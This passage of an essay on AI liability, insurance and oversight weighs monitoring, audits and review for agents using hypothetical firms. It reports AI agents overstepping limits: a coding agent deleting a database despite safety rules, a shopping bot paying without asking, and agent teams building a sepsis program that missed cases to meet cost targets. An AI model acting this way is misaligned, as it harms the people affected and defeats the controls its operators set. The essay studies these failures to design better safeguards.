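Cowbell assesses how well a business can observe its AI tools, how much authority those tools have and what controls apply to them. The start-up AIUC combines a standard for AI agents with independent audits and insurance. AIUC's prices reflect how safe the system is, according to Fortune (2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, requires outside experts to test for made-up answers and unauthorised actions at least every three months, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. The Cloud Security Alliance describes tests against realistic attacks, followed by a full audit.

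Testing every three months might not help SHOP's buyers. If the adapter went on sale the day after a test, all 2,000 of them could buy it before the next test.

Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, wants to continuously monitor every agent a company runs, block bad decisions before they take effect and insure the remaining risk. This is close to Shavell's case of an insurer that can observe how much care the policyholder takes. But Harbor would pay for errors and not for sales lost through blocking, so it might block too much.

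Harbor launched in October with $10 million in funding, according to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026). Even if it set aside all of that money for claims, it could cover only 83 losses the size of SHOP's, and one faulty model could cause more than 83 at once. It would need larger insurers to share the risk.

#### Immunity and no-fault funds

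Haykel discusses two alternatives to ordinary liability. One is immunity for companies that accept measures such as outside audits and public disclosure. If immunity required human review, SHOP could avoid the whole 5% risk by hiring the reviewer, so the threshold would be $50,000, as under negligence. SHOP would also know the requirements in advance, which would remove much of the risk that a court misjudges its care.

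The other alternative is a no-fault fund, which compensates people regardless of who was to blame. It could pay SHOP's buyers quickly, but unless operators that took fewer precautions had to contribute more, it would have the same weakness as insurance without monitoring.

### Which kinds of oversight work

An operator might try to save money by having AI agents check one another's work. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning AI Teams* with five of Anthropic's Claude models. They compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, and ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times.

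In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so no program could meet both goals on the test data. The task tested which goal the agents would sacrifice.

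The teams missed more sepsis cases than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. The gap was 35 or 36 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but about 5 points with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Here Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. An operator therefore can't predict a team's behavior by testing one agent, or even by testing the team on a different job.

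Having agents approve one another's work didn't work reliably, even when they were told specifically to look for safety problems, and neither did giving the team a group chat. The most dependable remedy was to have the project manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one agent the safety lead, with permission to change any part of the program. In the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent or better. In the recommender task, it brought them within a few points of a single agent for every model except Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind.

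The teams' main problem was diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent did its own part and left the overall result to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice the harm and try to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between the two in the sepsis task. The link was weaker in the recommender task.

The study is a limited guide for SHOP. It covers only Claude models, and a Claude model judged from the transcripts whether agents had noticed a problem or tried to fix it. The agents were building software, not answering customers, and no human reviewers took part. Still, the study gives courts and insurers a good reason not to accept "our agents check each other" as proof of care. If SHOP spent $2,500 on extra agents and the risk stayed at 5%, a court that treated those agents as adequate review would excuse SHOP even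 though its buyers were no safer.

Human reviewers have their own weaknesses. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that both experts and beginners monitored automated systems less carefully when they had other tasks, and that simple practice didn't fix this. SHOP's reviewer would also have only nine seconds for each of 40,000 orders, since $2,500 a month buys 100 hours at $25 an hour.

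The reviewer doesn't need to read every conversation, though, because the adapter error repeats. If one order in twenty involves the wrong answer, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 99.4% chance of including at least one. Even a reviewer who recognised only half of the wrong answers would have a 92% chance of finding the problem. Reviewing 100 conversations a week, at five minutes each, would cost about $830 a month.

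If the weekly check caught the error after 500 sales, the loss would be $30,000 instead of $120,000. Under strict liability, SHOP's expected monthly cost would fall from $2,750 to about $2,330, including the reviewer's pay. The check would still save money if only 30% of buyers claimed. SHOP would therefore choose it, even though it would refuse to pay $2,500 for full review. Sampling works much less well against rare errors or a single expensive mistake.

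AGENCY's lost weekend was a mistake of that kind, and a limit on what the agent can do is a better safeguard than a later review. The limit has to work even if the agent ignores its instructions. PocketOS's coding agent deleted the database despite written safety rules. Operator, the shopping bot, bought the expensive eggs even though, as Haykel notes, OpenAI had designed it to ask before paying. AGENCY should therefore set its daily spending limit in its account with the advertising platform and give the agent no power to change it.
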